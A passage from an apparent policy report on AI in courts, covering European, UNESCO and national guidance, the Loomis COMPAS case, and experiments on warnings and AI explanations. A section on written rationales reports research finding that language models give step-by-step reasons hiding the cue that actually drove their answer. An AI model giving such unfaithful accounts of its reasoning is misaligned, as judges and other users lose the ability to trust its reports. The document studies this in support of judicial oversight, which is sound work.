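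CEPEJ also says judges should understand a tool's limits and thoroughly review every output before using it in a decision. If AI summarizes a judgment, an appeal or another procedural document, the judge should verify that the summary matches the original. CEPEJ warns of a "bubble effect", in which a judge is so impressed by a tool that she stops consulting case-law databases and the underlying documents. This fairly describes what went wrong with the tenant's email. CEPEJ wants training to prevent the effect.

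Under the same guidelines, judges do not have to justify departing from an AI recommendation. This protects their independence and may also affect how they use the tool. If a judge had to write an extra page only when she overrode a tool, following it would be easier. The CEPEJ guidelines remove that pressure toward overreliance. A judge must still give the parties ordinary reasons for the result, but she does not have to explain why she rejected the output, even if it was correct.

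CEPEJ also says that courts should use only interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making, which is hard to reconcile with its other recommendations. Read literally, this would exclude the large language models behind today's chatbots, which even experts cannot fully interpret. Yet CEPEJ lists summaries and drafts among the suitable uses of generative AI. Its recommendation in the same paragraph that systems should be able to indicate the source of each statement they generate is more workable. A judge can follow these references to documents, but they won't lead her to any that a summary left out.

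The guidelines describe themselves as practical advice. They suggest that procedural rules should require parties to disclose their use of generative AI and sanction those who don't, but they propose no sanction for judges who fail to document their own use.

UNESCO published guidelines in December 2025 for both court systems and individual judges. Their 15 principles include explainability and telling people when and how courts use AI, according to Rath's *UNESCO Global AI Guidelines for Judicial Systems* (2025). UNESCO cannot bind courts or judges, but its advice can become binding if a national court adopts it. Paraguay's Supreme Court has adopted a regulation that requires disclosure when AI tools influence judicial processes, according to Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support*.

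The judiciary of England and Wales leaves more to the judge. Its 2025 guidance makes judges personally responsible for material produced in their name, but says they generally don't have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. On this view, a chatbot's draft is like a note from a judicial assistant, which English judges don't normally mention either. The comparison is limited, because a judge can ask an assistant why an email is missing from a note and get an honest account, whereas a chatbot may give a plausible reason unrelated to how it wrote the summary.

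The Canadian Judicial Council's 2024 guidelines put more weight on the choice of tool. They say that courts should use AI that can give understandable explanations of its output, and that judges may not delegate their decisions to a computer program. The guidelines are advisory and leave the wording of a judgment to the judge and her court. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*, Brazil's National Council of Justice has also approved rules that let judges use AI for support but keep them responsible for the final decision.

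Paraguay therefore requires disclosure, CEPEJ and UNESCO advise it, and England and Wales mostly leaves it to the judge.

### The tenancy judgment under these rules

If the judge issues her judgment in October 2026 without mentioning the chatbot, she will probably break no EU rule on disclosure. The GDPR gives the tenant no right to an explanation because a judge decided the case, Article 50(4) exempts a text that the judge has reviewed and taken responsibility for, and Article 86 may not yet have any effect. She will, however, have ignored CEPEJ's advice by not documenting her use of the chatbot and not checking the summary properly. An English judge would not normally have to mention the chatbot either, but she would be just as responsible for the mistake.

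The tenant's position could be better by 2028 if the chatbot counts as a high-risk system and is not exempt as an older one. The court would then have to tell her that it used the system, and she could ask what role it played. She might learn that it had summarized the correspondence and drafted two paragraphs, and guess from this why the judgment overlooks her email. She would still not have the summary, which neither Article 26 nor Article 86 expressly entitles her to see.

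CEPEJ's guidelines would help her more, because their safeguards for a fair trial include a recommendation that all parties have equal access to AI-generated outputs. If both sides received the summary before the judgment, the tenant could point out the missing email in time for the judge to correct the mistake. Neither of them would need to understand how the chatbot works. Equal access only helps with errors that the parties can recognize, so it would do less for a defendant with a risk score.

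### Evidence on compliance and effect

CEPEJ's guidelines cite a randomized trial on how persuasive chatbots are, but no study of whether judges check more carefully when they must document their use of AI. Nobody can measure compliance with Articles 14 and 26 in EU courts yet, because those duties have not taken effect.

The available figures mainly concern AI use. UNESCO (2024) reports that in a 2023 survey, 44 percent of judicial operators already used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, while only 9 percent said that their organizations had issued guidelines or provided training. In October 2025 CEPEJ surveyed its network of court technology contacts and received answers from 33 member states. Of these, 46 percent confirmed that their courts used generative AI, and about three quarters of that group mentioned standard products such as Copilot or ChatGPT. The most common uses were summarizing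 documents and other editorial work. The two surveys covered different groups, so they do not establish a trend. The figures also do not show how often judges disclosed their use of AI or caught a mistake.

Il Sole 24 Ore's *Justice* reports that Italy's judicial council updated its AI guidelines after the Ministry of Justice had tested Microsoft 365 Copilot. Such a trial can reveal problems with the software, but it would have to compare judges working under different rules to show whether disclosure makes them more careful.

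Courts could make such a comparison while following CEPEJ's plan for introducing generative AI in stages. The plan recommends A/B tests, in which similar groups work under different conditions, to measure efficiency. A court could also use them to test a disclosure rule by applying it to some judges before others. It could compare the chatbot's logs with the published judgments to see how many judges complied. To find out whether the rule improved their decisions, the court would have to check a sample of summaries against the files, then count how often judges in each group corrected errors and how often they rejected accurate passages.

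## Wisconsin's written warning about risk scores

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ordered that sentencing judges receive a written warning with any score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Loomis's judge had cited such a score. The justices expected judges who knew the tool's limits to give its scores the right weight. This is a modest version of the scholars' claim, since a judge only has to read about the tool, not explain how it works. Researchers have since tested this version, though on ordinary people rather than judges.

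### Eric Loomis and his score

Prosecutors in La Crosse County accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offenses. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, two of the less serious charges. The prosecution dropped the other three, but under the plea agreement the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

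The judge ordered a background report on Loomis, which included his COMPAS results. COMPAS uses an offender's criminal file and an interview to rate him from one to ten on three scales: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general, and violent reoffending. Loomis was rated high risk on all three. In the report, the state's Department of Corrections cautioned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence is or whether an offender goes to prison.

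The file already contained a warning about the risk scores, but the prosecutor cited them anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community" and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history, his record under supervision and the risk scores. The two sentences added up to six years in confinement and five under supervision.

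Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the score had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He couldn't check how COMPAS had arrived at his scores because Northpointe, the company behind it, treats its method as a trade secret. He also objected that the program takes gender into account and that it compares people with groups, although he had a right to an individual sentence. A defense expert, David Thompson, added that the judge didn't know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

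The Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, it noted that the COMPAS report listed 21 questions and answers about Loomis, including his 12 previous arrests, and that he could have challenged any mistakes. He could check those inputs, but nobody in the courtroom can tell whether the program gives 12 arrests too much weight. The justices accepted that letting a score decide the sentence would raise a constitutional problem, but they allowed judges to weigh a score along with other information. They also held that taking gender into account makes the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender.

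### The limits and the five cautions

The court then limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may use it to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether someone could be supervised safely in the community, and set the conditions of supervision. They may not use it to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether community supervision would be safe. They must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. These limits are hard to apply because a judge who keeps some offenders out of prison for their low scores is, in practice, counting higher scores against others.

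In Wisconsin, every background report with a COMPAS risk score must list the score's limits. The report should also give the judge five cautions, but these leave many questions unanswered for a judge looking at a score of, say, 8.

| Caution | What the judge still doesn't know |
|---|---|
| The maker has invoked trade secrecy to avoid revealing how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores | Whether the 8 is wrong |
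| Scores come from group data and can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual | Whether this defendant resembles the rest of his group |
| Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk | How large the distortion is, if there is one |
| COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a study checking it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating | Whether scores in Wisconsin run too high or too low |
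| COMPAS was meant for corrections officials' decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and its makers did not develop it for sentencing | How much weight an 8 deserves at sentencing |

Only the caution about minority offenders suggests a direction in which the score might be wrong, and it gives no size.

The court could hardly have made its warning more precise, because the research conflicted. A New York study had found COMPAS's accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 report for California's prison department found no sound evidence that the tool predicted reoffending among the state's inmates. A 2010 study for the same department called it reliable, although its violence scale fell short of the usual standard. An analysis of data from Broward County, Florida, found that Black defendants were far more likely than white ones to be wrongly rated as higher risk, a finding Northpointe disputed.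 The justices wrote that they were in no position to judge the science and left that to trial judges, who are hardly better placed to do it.

A comment in the *Harvard Law Review* doubted that such warnings would make judges more skeptical. The wording of the cautions supports that doubt, because a judge who learns that some studies have raised questions could reasonably cut the weight of a score by half, by a tenth or not at all. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections expects its own staff to disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases, because of circumstances that the tool does not register. The court had this figure available and could have used it to give judges a rough idea of how often to expect an override, but did not include it in the cautions.

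Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but would have required judges to evaluate the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record each time they considered it. She expected this to keep them up to date with the research and give appeal courts something to review. Her idea resembles the global technical explanation that Hendrickx proposed eight years later. Both have the same practical problem, which is that judges can struggle to find out how a tool works, as the Supreme Court just had. According to Abrahamson, the justices repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. They had also refused Northpointe's request to file a brief on the subject, although she wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get."

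Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, by which she meant depending on it for the sentence. An appeal court will struggle to tell the two apart. Loomis's trial judge had never seen the five cautions, yet the Supreme Court upheld the sentence, largely because the judge said it would have been exactly the same without the score. He may well have been right, since the crime and the criminal record supported the same sentence, and Loomis's own lawyer said he would not have challenged it if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. But the judge could not check this by repeating the hearing without the score.

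### A test with former jurors

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They recruited 878 Americans who had jury experience but no professional role in the courts, and used fifty past cases in which they knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants saw a machine's prediction, estimated how likely the defendant was to reoffend, and decided whether to grant bail.

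*Loomis* was about sentencing, but bail decisions suit an experiment because their outcomes are easier to check. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi also treat bail decisions as a typical example of human decisions made with machine advice.

The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants got no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend.

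People can revise their estimates and still make the same decisions. Suppose a participant detains anyone whose chance of reoffending she puts above 50 percent. If a warning lowers her estimate for a defendant from 75 to 65 percent, she still detains him. In terms of the scholars' claim, she has noticed the tool's limits, but this hasn't changed her decision.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača then varied the experiment to see whether something else would change the decisions.

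| What participants received | Result |
|---|---|
| The court's warnings | No effect on bail decisions |
| The warnings in plain language | Essentially the same |
| Plain language plus information that the machine's accuracy was low | Essentially the same |
| The court's warnings, with the prediction shown before any decision | No effect on bail decisions |
| A larger share of violent cases, with predictions of either general or violent reoffending | Essentially the same |
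| Feedback on outcomes and a reward for getting them right | Small effect, with weak statistical support |
| Feedback, a reward and strong graphical warnings | People followed the advice less, especially when it was closer to the truth |

Legal phrasing was probably not the main obstacle, since the plain-language version didn't work either. Telling people about the machine's low accuracy is a more interesting test because it supplies some of what Wisconsin's cautions leave out, but it didn't change the pattern. People's tendency to stick to a first answer doesn't explain the result, because the court's warnings also had no effect on bail decisions when people saw the prediction before deciding anything.

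The strong graphical warnings did make participants less likely to follow the machine's advice, but the effect was larger when that advice was closer to what the defendant later did. This is worse than the general distrust in the example of the 100 cases, because most of the extra rejections were of the better advice.

One possible reason is that a frightening warning makes people pull back most from strong predictions. If a tool has any skill, its strong predictions are right more often than wrong, so discounting them usually adds more errors than it prevents. The effect depended on conditions that courts don't normally provide. Judges receive no bonus for correct predictions, and they rarely get quick feedback, or any feedback about the people they detain.

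### One caution on its own

In another experiment, researchers tested one sentence from Wisconsin's warning on 225 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker read 40 short profiles of real people arrested in Broward County, listing their race, sex, age, charge and criminal record, and predicted whether each person would commit another crime within two years. Workers earned $1, plus another $2 if more than 65 percent of their predictions were correct.

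The researchers divided the workers into three groups of 75. Those who saw only the profiles were right 54.2 percent of the time. Those who also saw the COMPAS scores were right 51.0 percent of the time, and those who saw the scores with the caution about minority offenders were right 53.5 percent of the time. Neither the scores nor the caution made a statistically significant difference. When asked how they had used the scores, participants described ignoring them, starting from them or checking their own views against them, and none mentioned the caution.

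This is limited evidence against the full warning, because groups of 75 can miss small effects and the workers read only one of the five cautions. The researchers also compared accuracy, which doesn't show whether the caution made people follow the scores less often. COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time, so on average the workers would have done better by copying it, and making them more skeptical could easily have made their predictions worse.

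In a follow-up experiment, the same researchers showed one group scores three points lower than the real ones and another group scores three points higher, within the limits of the scale. The groups gave the same defendants average risk ratings of 3.88 and 5.96, respectively. The scores evidently influenced participants' ratings, even though the earlier experiment had found no clear effect on accuracy. Nobody in the follow-up received a warning, so it can't show whether a warning would have weakened that influence.

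### Warnings about a fictional medical AI

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report more encouraging results from a different task. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue samples. Each sample had dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which color was more common. For the first 60 pictures, a simulated AI system displayed its answer above the sample. It gave ten wrong answers, all on the same type of sample, in which one particular color outnumbered the other 60 to 40. The researchers then switched the AI off and showed 25 more pictures to see whether people would repeat its mistake.

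They ran three experiments. In the first, with 175 students, some read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80 percent were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The second gave 198 people recruited online a general message that AI can help to reduce human error, and half of them also read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased or make mistakes. The third repeated this with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but worked without AI.

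The table gives the percentage of mistakes on the type of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

| Experiment and group | With the AI on | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no information on accuracy | 29 | 19 |
| 1: "80 percent correct" | 20 | 13 |
| 1: "20 percent wrong" | 13 | 7 |
| 2: no warning | about 30 | about 28 |
| 2: general warning | 17 | about 14 |
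| 3: no warning | 35 | 24 |
| 3: general warning | 32 | 15 |
| 3: general warning, no AI at any point | 4 | 6 |

Students who read about the 20 percent error rate made fewer than half as many of these mistakes as students who read nothing. Vicente and Matute suggest giving users an error rate rather than an accuracy rate. Their data only weakly support this advice, because the difference between the "20 percent wrong" and "80 percent correct" groups was not statistically significant. Even the difference between the "20 percent wrong" group and the uninformed students was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase.

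The general warning cut mistakes by roughly half in the second experiment, but it barely helped in the third while the AI was on. Warned participants accepted many bad recommendations, and made eight times as many mistakes on those samples as people who worked alone. Once the AI was turned off, the warned group did about as well as people who had never used it, while the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used it. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning stopped people from absorbing the AI's bias. They may be right, but the difference between the warned group's error rate (15 percent) and the unwarned group's (24 percent) was not statistically significant.

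The written warnings had a clear advantage over the graphical ones in the bail experiment, because they did not seem to make people reject correct recommendations. In the student experiment, the groups did equally well on the samples the AI got right.

The uninformed students guessed that the AI was wrong 22 percent of the time. This was closer to the true rate of 17 percent than either informed group's guess, yet they made the most mistakes. Guo and colleagues' distinction fits this case well, because these students had a good idea of the tool's overall accuracy but still followed it on samples it got wrong.

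### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that participants could check the tissue samples by looking at them. In the third experiment, people without AI made mistakes on only 4 percent of the samples that misled the others. By contrast, the online workers who predicted crimes without a score were right 54 percent of the time, little better than chance. A warning can persuade someone to take a second look, which is usually enough to judge a tissue sample correctly. But a judge who looks again at a criminal record is left about as uncertain as before, and may trust the score less without knowing when to reject it.

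Practice probably also helped Vicente and Matute's participants. Before working with the AI, they had to classify practice samples, some with immediate feedback, and get at least five out of six right in the final round. They therefore knew the rule and had evidence that they could apply it. The AI's mistakes were also consistent, so an attentive person could notice that it failed on one kind of sample. The caution about minority offenders suggests a similar pattern, but a judge cannot confirm it from one defendant's file.

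Differences in wording explain less. Engel and Grgić-Hlača's participants made much the same decisions whether they read legal language, plain language or information on accuracy. In the tissue experiments, the same general warning worked well once and poorly the next time. Timing doesn't easily explain the results either. Vicente and Matute gave their warning once, at the start, and then showed each sample together with the recommendation. In one version of the bail experiment, participants also saw the prediction from the start, and the court's warnings still did not improve their decisions.

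If checking is what matters, a court could write a warning that tells judges and lawyers what to check. COMPAS reports such as Loomis's list the answers that went into the score, so a notice could tell the judge or defense lawyer to compare the number of arrests with the official record. This would catch a wrongly entered arrest, but it would not reveal whether the program gives arrests too much weight. For a chatbot's summary of a tenancy file, a notice could tell the judge to read the correspondence before accepting any statement about what the tenant failed to do. None of these experiments tested a warning of this kind.

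A warning can also do harm if it describes a fault the tool doesn't have. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which people who read an explicit warning about bias were less likely to trust a fair model. That finding is about trust, so it doesn't prove that they made worse decisions, but it gives courts a reason to keep warnings accurate. The Wisconsin Supreme Court wanted its cautions updated as new research appeared. If a study showed that COMPAS scores were accurate for Wisconsin, an old notice saying that no such study existed would give judges a bad reason to ignore the scores.

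### What lay people can show about judges

None of these experiments used judges. *Stuck on Suggestions* and the other work on automation bias give some reason to expect similar weaknesses in professionals, though perhaps not to the same degree. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) points out that lay participants in such research only make predictions, while experts also make actual decisions. It still argues that lay participants' behavior can reveal general features of how people work with algorithms, and that their accuracy can serve as a benchmark for experts.

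The influence of a number on judgment seems to be one of these general features. In a 2006 experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, judges rolled loaded dice before proposing a prison sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a low number proposed five months on average, and those who rolled a high number proposed eight. Legal training did not protect them from an obviously irrelevant number, so it would be unwise to assume that it protects them from a risk score, which at least looks relevant.

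How judges respond to a warning is harder to infer. They have seen many more defendants than the average juror, and they may know from experience which facts a score tends to miss. They also hear from both sides, so a defense lawyer can apply a vague caution to the defendant's case, for example by showing that most of his arrests came before he stopped drinking. Participants in a bail experiment who read a paragraph on a screen don't get that kind of help. But judges, unlike participants, face blame for a bad release, which might lead them to follow a high score even if they take the cautions seriously.

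Researchers can add some features of judicial work to an experiment one at a time, such as deciding on another person's behalf or having to justify departures from legal doctrine. Reproducing all of them together, or imitating years of routine, is much harder. Vicente and Matute's online participants saw their warning once and finished the task in about 14 minutes. A sentencing judge in Wisconsin may see the same five cautions in hundreds of reports, and she may eventually stop reading them.

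## Experiments that show people reasons for an AI recommendation

Wisconsin's cautions are the same for every defendant, so a judge can't use them to work out which scores to doubt. An AI explanation varies by case, so a judge who reads the reasons for a particular high score might notice that the tool counted one arrest twice. Researchers have run dozens of experiments to test whether seeing such reasons helps people reject wrong outputs. On the whole it hasn't, although people who see the reasons often follow the tool slightly more.

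### Forms of AI explanation

A judge could come across several common forms.

| Form | What the user sees | Example from a court |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted inputs | The words that most affected the output | A tool that sorts appeals marks "received on June 14" in yellow in an appeal it classes as late |
| Feature weights | How far each fact raised or lowered the result | A risk report shows that two missed court dates added 3 points and the defendant's age took away 2 |
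| Written rationale | Reasons in ordinary sentences | A chatbot writes that the tenant reported the leak too late because her first letter about it is dated April 20 |
| Cited evidence | References to the sources | A summary of the correspondence gives a page of the file after each statement |
| Confidence figure | The estimated chance that the output is right | A tool that classes a contract term as unfair adds "72 percent certain" |

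A confidence figure is easy to confuse with a risk score. "65 percent likely to reoffend" is a risk score, and a confidence figure would measure how reliable that estimate is.

A complex model has no list of points to print, so separate software has to estimate how much each fact counted. A common method called SHAP alters the facts of a case and records how the output changes. If a defendant's score drops sharply without his missed court dates, those dates get a large weight. Researchers can test highlighted words in a similar way, by deleting them to see whether the model becomes less certain of its answer, and then keeping only those words to see whether the answer stays the same.

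### Reasons the model did not use

Written rationales are the easiest kind of explanation to read but among the hardest to test. A chatbot predicts likely words, so the reasons it gives may not be the ones that affected its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by the computer scientist Jingyi Sun, distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent and convincing, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A written rationale can easily be plausible without being faithful.

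In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave language models multiple-choice questions with worked examples, arranged so that the right answer in the examples was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions. Their step-by-step reasoning did not mention the pattern and instead gave ordinary-looking arguments for the chosen option.

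Sun describes another test, in which a researcher inserts a word into the input. If the answer changes, a faithful explanation should mention that word. Suppose a chatbot recommends detention and its rationale cites two missed court dates. If a researcher deletes the prosecutor's request for detention from the file and the recommendation changes to release, the request evidently mattered, so a rationale that omits it is misleading even if both missed dates are real.

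Newer work has made such tests harder to interpret. As Sun reports, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) object that a model may leave out an influential cue because it had too little computation to write out its full reasoning. Tutek and colleagues (2025) tried a more direct test, making the model unlearn the content of one reasoning step and checking whether its answer changed. Other researchers then found that unlearning irrelevant or scrambled text could also change the results substantially. When Sun and colleagues trained models to do better on one faithfulness test, the models did not consistently improve on others. A company could therefore truthfully tell a court that its chatbot's rationales had passed a faithfulness test, even though they might fail another.

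Whether a rationale reflects what drove the model's answer matters only if the judge copies it into her judgment as an account of how the tool reached that answer. She can use it to check the case file either way. For example, if the rationale is that the tenant's first letter about the leak is dated April 20, she can search the file for an earlier one.

### Used cars

One of the clearest recent experiments concerned used cars rather than law. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars whether the asking prices in 16 online listings were reasonable or too high. Participants saw photographs, technical details and a recommendation from the language model GPT-5.1, and half also read a written rationale. Three car experts determined the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the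 model was right 75 percent of the time.

The rationales raised the share of correct recommendations that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People overrode 40.0 percent of the wrong recommendations without a rationale and 37.7 percent with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These figures fit the earlier calculation about blind acceptance. Out of 100 recommendations, people without a rationale accepted about 67 and decided 62 cases correctly, while people with a rationale accepted about 72 and decided 65 correctly. Blindly accepting 67 and 72 recommendations would have produced about 59 and 61 correct decisions. So roughly two of the three extra correct decisions came from following a mostly reliable tool more often. The third might reflect better choices about when to follow it, but there was no statistical support for that in the experiment.

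When participants overrode the model, they were more than twice as likely to reject a correct recommendation as a wrong one. Both groups would have been right more often, 75 percent of the time, if they had accepted every recommendation. Similarly, Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. If the participants had been more accurate than the model, the same increase in following its recommendations could have made their decisions worse.

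The researchers also varied whether people saw two partial assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. When the two agreed, seeing them raised the share of correct recommendations people followed from 70.8 to 80.0 percent, but it also lowered the share of wrong recommendations they overrode from 37.5 to 25.0 percent. When the two disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference. Agreement did not indicate accuracy, because the researchers had chosen the listings so that the model was right equally often whether or not the assessments agreed.

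A judge could make the same mistake with Eric Loomis's COMPAS results. He was rated high risk on all three scales, and the judge could count these ratings as three pieces of evidence, although they all came from the same file and interview. Explaining this to the judge might not prevent the mistake. Mishra and colleagues mention research in which people treated sources that depended on each other as independent confirmation, even after learning that only independent support should count.

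### Chatbot answers and the documents behind them

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), participants could open the evidence with one click, whereas car buyers had no document that could settle whether a price was fair. The researchers asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The system was right on half of them. Participants saw its verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two documents they could open, then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research.

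One group read a rationale for the verdict, another read an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third saw only a restatement of the verdict and the system's certainty. The table compares their choices with those in the car experiment.

| Experiment and group | Right outputs followed (%) | Wrong outputs followed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Car prices, no rationale | 69.9 | 60.0 |
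| Car prices, rationale | 74.6 | 62.3 |
| Fact-checking, verdict restated | 72.8 | 35.5 |
| Fact-checking, rationale for the verdict | 76.1 | 39.5 |
| Fact-checking, explanation of uncertainty | 71.4 | 32.1 |

The differences between the three fact-checking groups were not statistically significant. All three followed far fewer wrong outputs than the car buyers did, probably in part because they could read the documents. But they could also avoid a decision by asking for more research, whereas a judge can sometimes adjourn a hearing but must eventually decide.

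The explanations made people less likely to open every document. In the two groups that read explanations, 55 and 57 percent did so, compared with 83 percent in the group without one. This didn't measurably increase mistakes, perhaps because the explanations summarized short documents reasonably well and people went back to the evidence when an explanation looked flawed. Checking the evidence only then would be riskier in the tenancy case, where nothing in the summary looked flawed.

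In an early version of the experiment, Warren and colleagues asked people to decide whether each claim was true, with no time limit. Many read the evidence and paid little attention to the AI system. The researchers therefore changed the question to whether people would use the system's verdict, and gave them five minutes per claim. This made sense for studying how people use AI, but a court would often prefer the behavior in the early version. A judge deciding whether she can use an AI summary may look only at the summary, while deciding whether a tenant reported a leak in time gives her a reason to open the file.

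*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, also found that explanations and sources affect people differently, this time with ordinary chatbot answers. The researchers first had people think aloud while using a chatbot, then tested the features that seemed to matter in a controlled experiment. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot listed sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. An explanation would contradict itself if, for example, it dated the tenant's first complaint to March 3 in one sentence and April 20 in another.

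According to Warren and colleagues, participants in that experiment clicked on at least one source only 22 to 28 percent of the time, so seeing that sources existed may account for much of the benefit. The researchers had made sure the sources were accurate, but lawyers and judges cannot assume the same of the precedents a chatbot cites. People may be more likely to read a source shown beside the answer, as in the fact-checking experiment, than one they have to click on.

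### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis that combined 33 studies from 27 articles, which makes its results less dependent on the oddities of one task. All the studies involved yes-or-no decisions. People who saw recommendations with explanations did better than people without any AI by 0.52 standard deviations, a moderate effect. But they did better than people who saw recommendations alone by only 0.09 standard deviations, so most of the benefit came from having a recommendation at all. In the car experiment, a difference of 0.09 would be about one percentage point of accuracy.

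Even the small gain is doubtful. It was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. Haag found no clear difference between feature weights, similar past cases and explanations of what would have changed the result. Once five unusual results were removed, the rest varied little, so there probably isn't a large group of studies in which explanations worked well.

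Because the meta-analysis measured only accuracy, even this gain could come mostly from people following good tools more, as in the car experiment.

### Why reasons so seldom expose errors

The dispute goes back to *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which tested whether explanations help people and AI do better together than either does alone. The tasks included logic questions from the American law school admission test. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. A good argument can persuade people even when the answer it supports is wrong.

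Fok and Weld argued in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps when it lets people verify the answer. A route drawn through a maze does this because anyone can trace it and see whether it hits a wall. A page reference in a summary also does this, at least for what the summary includes. Feature weights for a risk score don't let a judge verify the prediction. She can see that two missed court dates added 3 points and check that the defendant missed them, but she can't check whether he will miss the next one. The car experiment fits this argument because the rationales described how the model had assessed a listing but added no evidence about the car.

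Even when people can verify an answer, they may not think it worth the trouble. Vasconcelos and colleagues treated this as a choice between costs and benefits. Checking pays when the chance of an error (*p*) times the loss from that error (*L*) exceeds the effort of checking (*c*):

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a summary contains a serious mistake, and the judge considers such a mistake as bad as losing 50 minutes of work. Checking the summary is then worth 0.1 × 50 = 5 minutes to her, so she benefits only if the check takes less time than that.

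This assumes that the check always finds the error. If it finds only half of all errors, it is worth at most 2.5 minutes, so even the 3-minute check takes too long.

An explanation can affect this calculation in opposite ways. A page reference might cut an 8-minute search to 3 minutes, making the check worthwhile. But a fluent rationale might persuade the judge that the chance of a mistake is only 4 percent when it is still 10 percent. She would then think a check was worth only 2 minutes of her time and skip one that was worthwhile. The people who opened fewer documents in the fact-checking experiment may have reasoned this way, although nobody asked them to estimate these figures.

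Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea by having people solve mazes with a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on how difficult the task and the explanation were and on how much money was at stake. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that easily digested explanations reduce overreliance. Raees and Papangelis give everyday examples of how the stakes affect reliance. People are less likely to accept bad advice about an email to their boss than about whether a tweet sounds positive, because a mistake in the email would have worse consequences for them.

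### Whose loss counts

In court, the judge makes the check, but someone else suffers most from a mistake. If the judge misses the email about the leak, the tenant loses her case, while the judge risks some embarrassment and a reversal on appeal. Suppose the chance of error is 10 percent. If the judge counts only her own loss and values it at 20 minutes, a 2-minute check is justified. If she treats the tenant's loss as her own and values it at 200 minutes, a 20-minute check is justified.

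Feeling responsible could therefore reduce errors by making the judge care more about being wrong. However, the most relevant experiment suggests that an AI explanation may reduce that feeling.

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. A trained model advised them, and about half of the participants also saw how different facts had affected its answer. The model was normally very accurate, so the researchers altered some of its data to produce clear mistakes. They counted how often people gave up a correct first answer for a wrong recommendation.

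People who saw the explanations found the tool more transparent, and this perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer switches from a right answer to a wrong one. But people who found the tool more transparent also trusted its competence more and held the AI more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more switches to wrong answers. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects on switches from a wrong answer to a right one.

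A judge might go through a similar change. Once she can see that a score reflects missed court dates and age, she may start to see the tool more as a colleague who has considered the case. She may then rely on it instead of thinking through part of the case herself.

The evidence for this is limited. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but only measured trust and feelings of responsibility, in a questionnaire after the task, so people who had often deferred to the tool may have held it responsible to excuse themselves. The participants also had little to lose, whereas a judge signs her decision. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that explanations would make judges feel more responsible. The scholars' proposal that judges write their own accounts of using the tool might avoid the problem, because writing one makes it harder for a judge to treat the decision as the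 tool's.

### Making people think first

Better explanations help little if people don't think about them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions of the cognitive forcing that Miller's review describes. Some people had to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but they were unpopular, which could be a problem for a court that needs its judges to accept the software.

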